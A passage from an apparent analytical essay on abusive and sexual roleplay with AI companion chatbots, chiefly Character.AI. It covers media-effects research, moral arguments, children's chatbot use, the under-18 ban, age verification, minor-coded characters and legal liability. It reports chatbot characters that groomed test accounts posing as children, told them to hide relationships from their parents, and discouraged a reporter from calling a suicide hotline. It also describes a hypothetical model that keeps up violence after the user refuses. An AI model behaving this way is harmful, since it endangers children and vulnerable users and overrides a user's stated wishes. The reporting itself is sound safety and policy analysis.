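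Professional bodies have not settled the matter either. An American Psychological Association task force linked violent games to aggression and reduced empathy, but *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* notes that the task force found insufficient evidence of a link to crime. A 2020 reanalysis, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression*, concluded that the evidence didn't support the task force's position on aggression.

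The argument continued in 2026 over a two-year study of Czech adolescents, which had concluded that violent games had little effect. Two critics reanalysed the data and challenged that conclusion. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, replied that no reasonable way of measuring violent play consistently supported the theory that it causes aggression. They also complained that the theory's defenders could fit any result to it, by blaming the games if aggression rose and saying the damage was done before the study began if it didn't. Researchers who test abusive roleplay could face the same problem, so they should say in advance how large a change in attitudes would count as an effect and how soon it should appear.

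Experiments are better than surveys at ruling out selection, because the researcher decides who plays what. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, tested players before and after a long period of violent gaming. The games were Grand Theft Auto V and The Sims 3, and the period was two months, according to *Is playing violent video games a risk factor for aggressive behaviour?*. The tests covered empathy and sexist attitudes as well as aggression, which makes them unusually relevant to domineering characters. A later review lists the study among those that found no significant effect. Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022), in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*, likewise found that time spent on two shooting games had no measurable effect on players' aggressive feelings.

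This evidence makes it unlikely that acting out violence in fiction has a large effect on violence in general, but it is less relevant to abusive roleplay. Games are a better comparison than films because they respond to the player, but most players shoot at soldiers or gangsters and form no relationship with them. A chatbot user writes in their own words to a character who claims to love them. The game studies also measured aggression, whereas the user is usually the weaker party in abusive roleplay, so the more relevant question is whether they become more tolerant of a controlling partner.

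### Violent pornography and abusive romance

The correlations are larger for pornography. *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism with Sexual Aggression* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies from seven countries that found a correlation of 0.28 between how often people used pornography and whether they committed sexual aggression. That would account for about 8% of the differences between people in sexual aggression. The meta-analysis combined longitudinal studies, which followed people over time, with studies that surveyed them once. *Links of Perceived Pornography Realism* says the type of study made no significant difference, but Saqib and Davidson (2023), in *The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression*, describe what appears to be the same meta-analysis as finding a weaker link in the longitudinal studies.

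Saqib and Davidson also describe a later meta-analysis that separated violent from non-violent pornography. Non-violent pornography had mostly non-significant effects, while violent pornography had a small effect in both correlational studies and experiments. Across populations, sexual aggression was lower in places and periods with more pornography, though these also differ in many other ways. The result for violent pornography is the main reason not to dismiss normalisation because of the game studies. It also shows that what people watch matters as well as how much, a point made in *Pornography Violence Exposure Scale*. Chatbot surveys that measure only hours or companionship likewise don't measure the content of the conversations.

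Selection clearly plays some part. Men who are hostile towards women and have many casual partners are more likely to watch violent pornography, according to research reviewed in *The Role of Pornography Use in Intimate Partner Violence in Different-Sex Couples*. In one of those studies, differences in sex drive explained effects that researchers had previously attributed to pornography. The confluence model is a compromise in which pornography adds to the risk mainly for men who are already hostile and detached. Two American studies supported this, but a longitudinal study in Croatia found no effect at any level of risk. If the model holds for chatbots, a violent scene is harmless for most users but bad for a few, and a study that averages across all users could easily miss that harm.

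Most of this research concerns what men do to others. In longitudinal studies from several countries, frequent pornography use also predicted becoming a victim of sexual aggression, which is more relevant to users who play the victim. Neither finding shows that pornography was the cause, since people who use more of it may also, for example, have more partners or go to more parties. Chatbot users, unlike viewers, can also change the story, for instance by having the heroine leave.

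How realistic the fiction seems may matter too, because according to social learning theory, people are more likely to copy what they see if they find it realistic. The mafia husband's mansion and henchmen aren't realistic, but an argument with him by text message may look much like one with a real boyfriend. If so, users could learn more from an ordinary quarrel with a jealous partner than from a kidnapping.

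Abusive romance is the closest match in content, but there is little research on its readers. *Fiction or Not?* (Bonomi, Nemeth and colleagues, 2014) surveyed young women in the United States about the novel *Fifty Shades of Grey*, whose hero is rich, controlling and sexually dominant. Readers were more likely than non-readers to have had a partner who shouted or swore at them or showed signs of stalking. The survey doesn't show whether the reading or the relationship came first. A woman with a controlling partner might choose the book because she recognises him in the hero, or the book might make such a man seem attractive.

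In romance novels the cruel man usually reforms, so a reader might conclude that patience cures cruelty. She can't test that idea in a novel, because the ending is fixed, but a chatbot user can. When she is kind to the violent husband, he softens, because the model tends to go along with her. She might learn from repeated experience that kindness works, which would be dangerous to believe about a real husband. She could also practise telling him to leave, and find that easier than she expected. Nobody has measured which outcome is more common.

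### Evidence for relief

People who replay distressing situations with chatbots sometimes say it helps them. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on AI companions, found it easier to convey panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it. Such accounts are good evidence that people feel relief, but not that the relief lasts.

Many regular players of violent video games believe that the games help them get rid of aggression. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* argues that they mistake an improved mood for a fall in aggressive feelings. Someone who berates a chatbot after a bad day at work could make the same mistake. They may feel better because they had fun, or because an hour has passed. Feeling better is still a benefit, but other entertainment, such as a comedy, might provide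 it equally well.

Using fiction to cope can also be a sign of risk. Saqib and Davidson surveyed 412 men aged 17 to 25 and found that those who used pornography to manage their moods were more likely to report having committed sexual aggression, even after accounting for hostility to women and a detached attitude to sex. The study doesn't show that coping this way causes aggression, since other problems may have led to both. But it counts against assuming that fiction prevents aggression by giving it an outlet.

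Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, reviewed 58 sources and found the strongest evidence for therapeutic chatbots, which reduced symptoms over short periods in some settings. Evidence that open-ended companions reduce loneliness over long periods was still emerging. The results for therapeutic chatbots, which follow a structured treatment, can't support claims about a captor character on Character.AI, which follows whatever a stranger wrote in its greeting.

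### Users who are cruel to chatbots

The worry about users who play the bully or the violent partner is that they will treat people the way they treat characters. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) estimates that at most 4.96% of users' turns in conversations with AI contain mistreatment, or 0.90% after correcting for false alarms. These figures combine insults with attempts to trick the system and requests for harmful content, so a user who politely asks for a violent scene could be counted. They also don't show what happens to users afterwards.

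The closest test of whether behavior toward an AI carries over to people used an office task. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), about 150 people worked with ChatGPT, and some blamed it for poor performance while others praised it. They then wrote an email to an imagined subordinate who had missed a required testing step. People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more negative emails than those who had praised it. If the groups were similar in size, the gap was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

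This suggests that the way people treat a chatbot can affect how they write to a person immediately afterwards. But the experiment compared blame with praise, so praise may have made people kinder while blame did nothing. Participants were also working with ChatGPT rather than playing a part. Someone who has just played a cruel captor knows that the captor isn't them, and may find it easy to stop. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next day or become a habit.

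### Moral arguments that don't depend only on harm

Even if studies found no harm, some people would still object to acting out abuse for fun. One objection is that it coarsens the user's character:

1. People who repeatedly act out cruelty and enjoy it become readier to be cruel.
2. This readiness carries over from fictional characters to real people.
3. We ought not to make ourselves crueller to real people.
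4. So we ought not to act out cruelty for enjoyment.

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals. He thought we had no direct duties to them, but that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people as well. Many people have the same intuition about machines. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of being rude even to a rude robot, and one thought such behaviour would become a habit. Half also found the rudeness understandable to some extent, partly because robots have no feelings.

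The first two premises are empirical, and the evidence for them is weak. Actors and novelists also spend years imagining cruel people from the inside without obviously becoming cruel. A defender of the argument can drop the second premise and say that enjoying cruelty is a bad trait in itself, even in somebody who never hurts anyone. That version doesn't depend on the game studies, but it does depend on what the user enjoys. The argument is much more convincing against someone who wishes they could hold a real woman captive and settles for a chatbot than against someone who plays a captor because the story needs a frightening villain, although their messages could be identical.

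It also has little bearing on users who play the victim, because they aren't acting out cruelty. They might instead be practising putting up with it, though a woman who chooses and directs such a scene isn't being very submissive.

The second objection is that these stories express contempt for real victims. Stephanie Patridge (2011), in *The incorrigible social meaning of video game imagery*, argues that some images are so closely tied to a group's real oppression that we can't reasonably treat them as mere fiction. On this view, a person who laughs at such an image and says "it's only a game" shows a lack of concern for that group. Her argument could apply to a story that treats a beaten wife as light entertainment, because partner violence is common and mostly hurts women.

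The objection works only if the scene has a fairly stable meaning, and that meaning depends a lot on who is playing and why. A survivor who replays an assault is very unlikely to be expressing contempt for survivors. A woman who enjoys being the captive in a romance may be expressing something about her own desires. The objection is stronger when a user publishes a scene that mocks victims, or bases a character on an actual victim, because the message then affects other people.

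Defenders of the stories reply that fiction wrongs nobody, because the character can't suffer, the user has agreed to the scene, and no third person takes part. But some cases may not fit this description. The character may be a real singer who never agreed to appear as somebody's abusive boss, or the user may have a partner who would be harmed if the roleplay does make abuse seem normal. In the ordinary case of an invented mafia boss and a happy adult user, the reply is persuasive, provided that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs someone.

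### The gamer's dilemma and sex robots

The philosopher Morgan Luck tested that last assumption in *The gamer's dilemma* (2009). Most people think it is acceptable to commit murder in a video game, because no one really dies. No real child suffers in a game that depicts child abuse either, yet most people think playing it would be wrong. If the absence of a real victim excuses the murder, it should excuse the abuse as well. We must therefore find a morally relevant difference between them, accept both, or reject both.

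Luck considers several possible differences between virtual murder and virtual child abuse and finds none sufficient. One is that virtual abuse might lead to real abuse, but this would need evidence that it does so more than virtual murder leads to real murder. Another is that players usually kill in order to win, while someone who chose to act out child abuse would presumably enjoy the abuse itself. But some players do enjoy the killing, and most people don't consider them nearly as bad as someone who enjoys virtual child abuse.

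In *Resolving the gamer's dilemma*, Christopher Bartel (2012) proposed that virtual child abuse is a form of child pornography, and that such pornography is wrong because it makes inequality sexually attractive, which murder in a game normally doesn't do. Luck and a co-author replied that a game could include such abuse without depicting it pornographically, and that people would still object.

If making inequality sexually attractive is wrong, as Bartel proposes, then roleplay between a CEO and his assistant is wrong too, and so is much romance fiction. He could reply to this objection that adults can agree to play at inequality, as many couples do, whereas a child can't agree to sex at all. Consent seems a better place to draw the line, and it would explain why a story about an abused adult can be acceptable while one that sexualises a child is not. But it doesn't explain why many people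 are also uneasy about acting out the rape of an adult.

Robert Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, Rape, and Representation*, argues that it would be unethical to design a realistic female robot that refuses consent so that its owner can act out rape. He argues that this might lead to more real rapes, and that it also expresses disrespect for women and shows a serious defect of character. A chatbot that plays an unwilling captive does something similar in words. It can plead and argue, which a simple robot couldn't, but it has no body, and its text is closer to a novel.

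Sparrow's argument applies to users who play the attacker. When the user is the captive and the chatbot is the captor, the user isn't acting out an assault on anyone. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports that people with more hostile sexist attitudes were more interested in a sexual relationship with a robot, which is some evidence that hostility plays a part in that interest. This is another finding about who is attracted to robots, and it doesn't show that robots make anyone more hostile.

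In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2017), John Danaher argued that there is at least a provisional case for banning robots made for simulating these acts, because of what using them does to, or reveals about, a person's moral character. But in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate* (2017), he pointed out that designers and users can change what a robot symbolises. The same is probably true of a captive character. If she can refuse, escape or take control, the user is playing a story about two people, but if the creator has written her only to plead and give in, it is much harder to say what purpose the scene has besides abuse.

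## Children, teenagers and characters written as minors

The case for letting people play out abusive stories depends on the player being an adult who can agree to a story and walk away from it. But children and teenagers also play violent or sexual scenarios, often with characters written as adults. A separate problem is that some adults create or play with child-coded characters, whose descriptions state or imply that they are under 18. A platform could keep out every minor and still host thousands of sexualised child characters, or remove all those characters and still let a 12-year-old play a violent man's captive.

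### What children type to chatbots

Teenagers may not want to disclose sexual or violent roleplay in a survey. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app with an optional keyboard that records keystrokes. The researchers divided the text into "user-app-days", each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. A language model then labelled the 42,355 user-app-days by theme, and each could have several labels.

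| Theme | All days | Days at 16 and 17 | Days under 12 | Users with at least one such day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | 62% | 80% | 47–53% | 83% |
| Violence | 15% | 6–8% | 15–24% | 21% |
| Sexual roleplay | 15% | 2–8% | 11–19% | 16% |
| Romantic roleplay | 8% | 2–8% | 6–14% | 15% |

Most children used AI for things like doing homework and asking questions. About one in five ever typed something violent, and one in six took part in sexual roleplay.

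Violence and sexual roleplay took up a larger share of younger children's days than of older teenagers', partly because older teenagers more often used AI as a tool, which lowers the share of everything else. But younger children also tended to have more violent days in total. Children under 12 had about 8 to 12 recorded days each, compared with 14 or 15 for the oldest teenagers, which works out at roughly 1.2 to 2.8 violent days per younger child and 0.8 to 1.2 per older teenager. Parents may also have different reasons for monitoring a child of 10 and a child of 17. Maheux and colleagues suggest that younger children who already take risks may attract more monitoring, and that older ones may be better at avoiding it, for example by using a friend's phone.

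The violence label covers killing, shooting, punching and slapping, and a single mention is enough to label the whole day. A superhero's fight therefore counts the same as a story about a brutal boyfriend. The study also doesn't separate children who play the victim from those who play the attacker.

Children typed the most words on days that included violence, followed by days with sexual roleplay. Maheux and colleagues take this as a sign of greater engagement, but it may partly result from how days were labelled. The more a child types in a day, the more likely at least one line is to be violent, and stories take more words than maths questions. Violence and sexual roleplay also tended to occur on the same days. The two could have come from different conversations, but the researchers saw a lot of sexual roleplay that was itself violent.

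The keyboard recorded only the child's side, so we can't tell whether the child or the chatbot introduced the violence. It also missed chatbots built into apps like Snapchat, and anything typed in a web browser. Maheux and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because these children had unusually watchful parents and could switch the keyboard off. But some parents buy monitoring because they are already worried about a child, which would make the figures too high. Eight users were listed as one year old, so some of the ages are plainly wrong. Either a parent entered the wrong birth year or somebody else was using the device. Most importantly, the study didn't measure whether any of this affected the children.

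### Adults posing as children

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* examines what the characters say, which the keystroke data doesn't capture. Adult researchers from this campaign group, working with another, Heat Initiative, set up Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they chose ten characters likely to appeal to them, including celebrities and film heroes. They mentioned the child's age within the first five minutes of each chat. After 15 minutes they dropped the characters that gave only perfunctory replies, and had longer conversations with the remaining 26.

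In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies. The largest group, 296, involved grooming or sexual exploitation, always by characters with adult personas. Another 173 involved emotional manipulation, 98 violence or self-harm, 58 other risks to mental health, and 44 racism or hate speech. Some characters claimed to be real people, and several told the child accounts to hide a relationship from their parents. Replies like these are closer to abusive treatment than to depicted abuse, because they concern the supposed child's actual life.

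Reporters at Futurism had similar experiences in 2024, when Character.AI was open to anyone over 13. They found many characters devoted to suicide on the platform. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) reports that one of these characters discouraged a reporter from contacting a real hotline.

A test like this can show that safeguards fail. Character.AI had announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024, and both the accounts' registered ages and their messages indicated that the user was a child. If adult characters still had sexual conversations with these accounts, the protections didn't work reliably, however hard the researchers tried to provoke those conversations.

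The test can't show how often real children receive such replies. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, and an adult looking for failures has a reason to continue a conversation that one child might find boring or frightening and another might take much further. The 669 replies also aren't independent failures, since one conversation that goes wrong can produce dozens of them. An adult playing a child also can't show how a lonely 13-year-old would have felt.

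### Why arguments about adults don't carry over

The defence of abusive roleplay for adults assumes that users can agree to a story and change their minds, and that they usually judge best what is good for them. Both assumptions are false of young children and doubtful for many teenagers. An adult who reads dark romance has usually known some real couples and can recognise the jealous husband as a convention of the genre, while a 12-year-old who has never had a boyfriend has much less to compare him with. Children may also find it harder to leave if they believe a character's claim that it is a real person and will feel abandoned.

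A child can't consent to sex with an adult, so a company that supplies sexual conversation to a 12-year-old can't justify it by saying the child agreed. Although the invented character has no interests of its own, the child and the adults who run the product are real people.

Parents and governments restrict children on much weaker evidence than most of us would accept for adults. The lack of studies showing that abusive roleplay causes harm is a decent reason not to restrict adults, but it does little to justify offering it to children.

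These reasons become weaker as a person gets older. A 17-year-old who plays a mafia boss's wife is in many ways closer to an adult user than to a child of 11, but an age limit of 18 treats both minors alike. The reasons are also very strong against explicit sexual roleplay but fairly weak against a murder mystery.

### Teenagers' ordinary interest in dark stories

Teenagers have long read about murder, obsession and doomed love, sometimes for school. Maheux and colleagues are worried about what they found, but they also note that some sexual exploration is normal at this age. A total ban therefore removes some things teenagers could reasonably want, along with things no company should offer them.

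In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied Character.AI's official Discord server, where fans of the platform talk to one another. Half of the 4,172 members whose introductions they read gave an age between 13 and 17. They also analysed 148 posts in which minors discussed their characters, complained about the platform or asked for new features.

Some of these teenagers staged kidnappings and shootings, or chatted with toxic best friends and unstable mafia bosses. They complained when villains suddenly started behaving morally. Others wanted sad characters who would make them cry, or used cruel ones to vent their anger. One 15-year-old's favourite was Alice the Bully, one of the most-used characters on the platform. The teenager had found her through a YouTube video about putting her in her place, so at least some of her popularity may come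 from teenagers who want to beat a bully rather than be bullied.

Blake and colleagues compare such play to the way children starve their characters in The Sims, but don't claim all of it is harmless. Many of the young people were also writing seriously. Of the members under 18, 59% had created at least one character, and several said roleplay had improved their writing or given them story ideas.

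The same community complained about romance they hadn't asked for. Characters in family stories became romantic, and adult characters made advances towards the underage characters that users were playing. Some users wanted characters to ask for consent first. The filters let these unwanted romantic scenes through but interrupted ordinary fantasy violence, and one 13-year-old wanted to punch mafia bosses without getting a warning.

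Blake and colleagues conclude that simple age limits are too crude, and that systems should respond to why a young person wants a scene. This would be better than a keyword filter if it worked, but it would be difficult to infer the motive from the text because a bored teenager and a distressed one can type the same violent line.

The study probably makes teenage use look better than it is, because it relies on public posts by keen fans. A teenager harmed by the platform might not join its Discord server. Hardly anyone there mentioned romantic partner characters, perhaps from embarrassment, whereas romantic and sexual roleplay were common in the keystroke data. Even on this server, 57% of about 4,000 poll respondents, whose ages are unknown, chose 17 as the youngest age at which someone should use Character.AI unsupervised.

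### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. The decision followed several lawsuits over harm to young users and pressure from regulators, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, minors could chat for two hours a day, which the company planned to reduce to zero. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban took effect on that date. It covered only open-ended chat, and the company planned to let teenagers make videos, stories and streams with characters instead.

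Such a ban depends on knowing who is under 18. In August 2025, ParentsTogether Action found that Character.AI did not verify anyone's age, so a child could enter a false date of birth. The new system began with a model that estimated age from the kinds of characters a person chose to chat with and other information from the site or third parties, according to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. The company moved anyone flagged as a minor to the restricted version. Adults flagged by mistake could appeal through Persona, an outside verification company. PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, reports that they submitted a selfie and had to show government ID if the software couldn't confidently judge their age from it.

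A user's choice of characters can be a misleading clue to age. Such a model may mistake a 30-year-old who likes anime school stories for a teenager, or a 14-year-old who likes mafia husbands for an adult. The other information may correct some of these mistakes, but Character.AI doesn't seem to have published an error rate. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the checks from the start, although child-safety advocates praised the ban.

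Even a fairly accurate model for identifying minors could make many mistakes. Character.AI has more than 21 million American accounts. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users of 2.1 million accounts had declared an age under 18. Those accounts are easy to restrict, but finding the minors among the other 19 million is harder. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of these accounts belong to minors, and that the model catches 80% of the minors but also flags 5% of the adults. It would catch 760,000 minors, miss 190,000 and wrongly flag about 900,000 adults. Most of the people it flagged would be adults, even though it would classify about 94% of accounts correctly.

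Those adults must then choose between losing their chats and handing over a photograph or ID, which is uncomfortable for anyone and especially for someone whose chats are about being held captive. In *age assurance*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, Masnick describes a breach in September 2026 that exposed 153 million scans of driving licences held by an ID-verification company. He concludes that no age verification is safe. One breach doesn't prove this, because a system could delete each document after checking it, but users usually can't confirm that it does.

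### What is known about the ban's effects

Nobody seems to have measured how many minors stopped chatting, how many got past the checks or where the rest went. We can't infer the answers from Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 either. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in its filings that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

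The most obvious risk is that teenagers moved to other apps. Before the ban, children in the keystroke study were already using PolyBuzz and Chai for sexual and violent roleplay, and more than 100 had used ChatGPT for romantic roleplay. A teenager who switched to a rival that allows explicit material could be worse off. Others may have given up chatbots or gone back to writing fan fiction. Maheux and colleagues' data end two months before the ban. Running the same analysis on data from 2026 would show whether sexual and violent roleplay fell overall or moved to other apps, at least among children whose parents monitor them.

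The ban also did not delete old conversations. Rijo reports that forty attorneys general have intervened in the dispute over who may buy Character.AI's user chats, and that they want any buyer to honour users' decisions to opt out. For a teenager who spent two years confiding in a character, what happens to those records may matter more than whether new chats are possible.

The main alternative to a ban is a restricted version for teenagers. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that AI companies are adopting these versions along with age checks, much as social media companies did. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, but *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that most of the product's special safeguards failed. The group recommends that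 nobody under 18 use ChatGPT.

American states had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that blanket bans and age verification failed to protect children on social media and would cut them off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls can depend on the child's cooperation. On Character.AI, a parent could receive weekly activity reports only if the child added the parent's email address.

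### Characters written as minors

Kieserman and colleagues found that 21% of the 344 popular characters whose descriptions give an age were between 13 and 17. That is about 72 characters, or 5% of all 1,468 in the popular sample. In the random sample, the figure was 28% of the 157 characters with a stated age, which is about 44 characters, or 4% of the whole sample. Minors therefore seem to be about equally common in the two samples, although the published percentages, which exclude characters with no stated age, make them look more common among random characters. About 1% of all characters in either sample were explicitly under 13.

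The share of child-coded characters must be higher than these figures suggest, since most descriptions give no age but many of the school stories imply one. A child-coded character isn't necessarily sexual, however. Kieserman and colleagues link the young characters to the platform's young users, and a 15-year-old who plays a school story will naturally want classmates of the same age. If the ban has worked, this explanation is now weaker, because the people chatting with these characters are adults. Some adults enjoy school stories for innocent reasons, though, such as nostalgia or a fondness for anime.

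Other character descriptions set up intimacy between an adult and a minor or between relatives. Kieserman and colleagues gave these a separate label, "taboo", but don't say how many involved minors. They also reported one character to Character.AI because its description called it a paedophile, but it was still on the platform several months later.

López G. and colleagues searched five platforms for sexualised child-coded characters in January 2025 and found more than 10,000. Nearly all were on Chub AI, a site for sharing character descriptions that people can use with various models. It had 7,140 characters labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 labelled as minors in scenarios of sexual abuse. The researchers mention only "over 100 instances" on the other four platforms combined, including Character.AI. A ban on minors at Character.AI would therefore hardly affect the problem.

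The analysts counted labels and descriptions but didn't chat with the characters, so the counts don't show how many people used them, how the models responded or whether one person made hundreds. The searches would also have missed characters whose creators were vague about age. Some characters clearly had an audience, since the examples from Chub AI had between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each. Reddit users who made explicit characters largely agreed that minors shouldn't be on adult platforms, but they disagreed about sexualised child characters, which some thought went too far. Users of a 4chan technology board showed little concern about such characters.

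López G. and colleagues warn that such characters can lead people to illegal material showing real children. ParentsTogether Action adds that abusers could use them to practise grooming. Both claims are plausible, but neither group tested whether chatting with these characters makes anyone more likely to abuse a child. Others claim that fiction gives people attracted to children a harmless outlet, but there is no good evidence from chatbots for that either. The gamer's dilemma suggests that many people would reject these characters whatever the evidence showed.

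### The law on fictional and text-only material

Laws against sexual material involving minors mostly developed to deal with photographs and films of real children. Countries differ on whether these laws also cover invented children, and whether they cover text without images.

In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that Congress couldn't ban sexual images that appear to show minors if no real child was involved in making them. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which covers obscene drawings, cartoons and other images of minors. Written stories fall outside that provision, but general obscenity law can apply to them if they are patently offensive, appeal to a prurient interest and lack serious value. Prosecutions for text alone are rare. In 2021, a federal jury in Texas convicted the operator of a website that published stories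 about child sexual abuse, on charges that covered both text and drawings.

Canada's Criminal Code bans written material that mainly describes, for a sexual purpose, sexual activity with a minor. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception for work that a person creates alone and keeps private. A chatbot story may not qualify, because a model writes part of it and a company may store it. Australia's federal law can also cover fictional text, since it applies to material that describes a minor, or a representation of one, in a sexual way.

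In England and Wales, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess certain drawn or computer-generated sexual images of children, but the offence doesn't cover text. The Obscene Publications Act 1959 does cover published text, and the Court of Appeal held in 2012 that sending messages to one other person in a private online chat can count as publishing. It is less clear whether typing to a chatbot counts, since no human reads the messages. A creator who posts a character description for strangers to use has a much weaker claim that the material is private.

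## Who is responsible for what a character says

Suppose an adult opens a chat with the Character.AI partner who slaps the user in his greeting, and she replies that she is packing a bag. The model writes that he blocks the door and hits her. She steps out of the story and types that she doesn't want to play any more, but the model has him hit her again. The character's creator, the user and the company running the platform all contributed to this exchange, as did the model's developer if that is a different company.

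| | Contributed | Could foresee | Could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | The violent premise | More violence in many chats | The slap in the greeting, but no particular reply |
| User | The choice to play, and half of the story | Some violence, since the greeting contains it | A good deal, by rewriting or leaving, but only after reading each reply |
| Company | The prompt, the filters, the rankings and often the model | That some users would want to stop and some characters would carry on | The last blow, by ending the scene |
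| Outside model developer | The model's habits | Failures of this kind, but not this character | Some failures, through training |

The creator is responsible for the first slap, but an adult who wanted a bleak domestic drama has no reason to complain about it. The premise, the model and the user's own move all contribute to the blow at the door, which wrongs nobody if she is still playing willingly. The company is responsible for the last blow, because the user has by then refused as clearly as she can, and only the company can build something that ends the scene when she asks. It can't foresee this particular exchange, but with billions of prompts a day, it can be confident that some chats will go this way.

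The company also has more influence over how many people encounter the character. Someone who writes a violent partner for their own amusement can hardly expect 23 million interactions, whereas the company counts interactions and chooses which characters to show on its home page. Rules that put the main burden on creators would also have fallen partly on teenagers, since Blake and colleagues found that most of the under-18s on Character.AI's Discord server had made at least one character.

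### Whom users blame

Character.AI users disagree about who is at fault when a character behaves badly. Kieserman and colleagues found Reddit posts in which users blamed the company, the character's creator or the person chatting, though they don't report how common each view was.

One user blamed "trash" experiences on creators who didn't understand the platform. Some creators accepted the blame and took a character offline to rework it. But creators have to learn by trial and error how their text affects a character's replies, and some complained that a character derailed the story despite their work.

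Others blamed the person in the chat. When a character turned aggressive, one Reddit user asked what the person chatting with it had done to make it act like that. The question is fair because each message influences the next reply, but it could discourage people from reporting a character that ignored them. Some creators encourage users to take charge. One, whose character has almost 39 million interactions, tells them in its description to "make up the situation, roleplay however you want".

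A few users suspected that strangers were responsible, because they believed characters learn from other people's conversations. One wondered who was teaching the characters a particular fetish. A stranger's chat doesn't enter another user's prompt, but companies can train later models on conversations, so other people's chats could still influence what a character says.

Earlier research found a similar spread of blame. Kieserman and colleagues cite studies in which customers blamed a company for its service chatbot and Replika users tended to blame the developers. But after users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting abuse in 2016, some people publicly blamed those users or the chatbot itself instead. These studies measure who people think is responsible, which may differ from who could have prevented the harm. Users can see the creator's name on a character's page but not the prompt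 or the filters.

### Hosting a story and writing one

On Archive of Our Own, a person writes a violent story and the site stores it, while on Character.AI, a person writes a character's opening and the company's model writes the rest of its lines. Kieserman and colleagues consider this difference crucial because the company itself creates the risky content.

The company could answer that its model is a writing tool and the user who steers it is the author. This is persuasive when a user asks for a violent scene and gets one, but much less so when the model adds violence the user has just refused, because doing the opposite of what the user wants doesn't help them write.

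Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, wrote in an open letter in November 2024 that text from a chatbot that one user makes available to others counts as user-generated content. That label gives the platform duties in Britain to deal with illegal content and protect children, but in the United States it could excuse the platform from liability.

### Product defect, free speech and immunity

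American claimants usually sue over the product rather than the character's words. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous defect, such as a design that it could reasonably have made safer. A chatbot's alleged defect might be that it lacks an age check or a working way to stop a scene. Claimants also argue that the company was negligent, meaning that it owed users a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

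The first difficulty for claimants is that courts don't normally treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's contents. Claimants reply that they object to the system that produces the conversation. The distinction between the system and its content is easy to draw for an age check but harder for a model's tendency to escalate, because that tendency shows up only in words.

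Free speech is the companies' main defence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects violent video games, even when the buyers are minors. Courts had earlier rejected claims that a song by Ozzy Osbourne and the game Dungeons & Dragons had led young people to suicide. A legal ban on possessive husband characters in adult roleplay would probably fail for the same reasons. The defence is weaker when a company ignores a user's request to stop, because her right to receive speech does not justify continuing to send her speech she has refused.

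A company may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which a website is generally not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. Section 230 therefore probably protects Character.AI for a greeting that a creator typed, but it is a poor fit for the replies, which the company's model generates. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the immunity might not cover text that AI produces, but the court has never decided the question. Whether the immunity covers the ranking of characters is also unclear, because appeals courts disagree about whether a platform is immune for what it recommends.

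### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia brought the leading case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI's characters. According to Dupré, she sued the company, its two founders and Google, its financial backer, and argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse. She did not sue the people who had written the characters.

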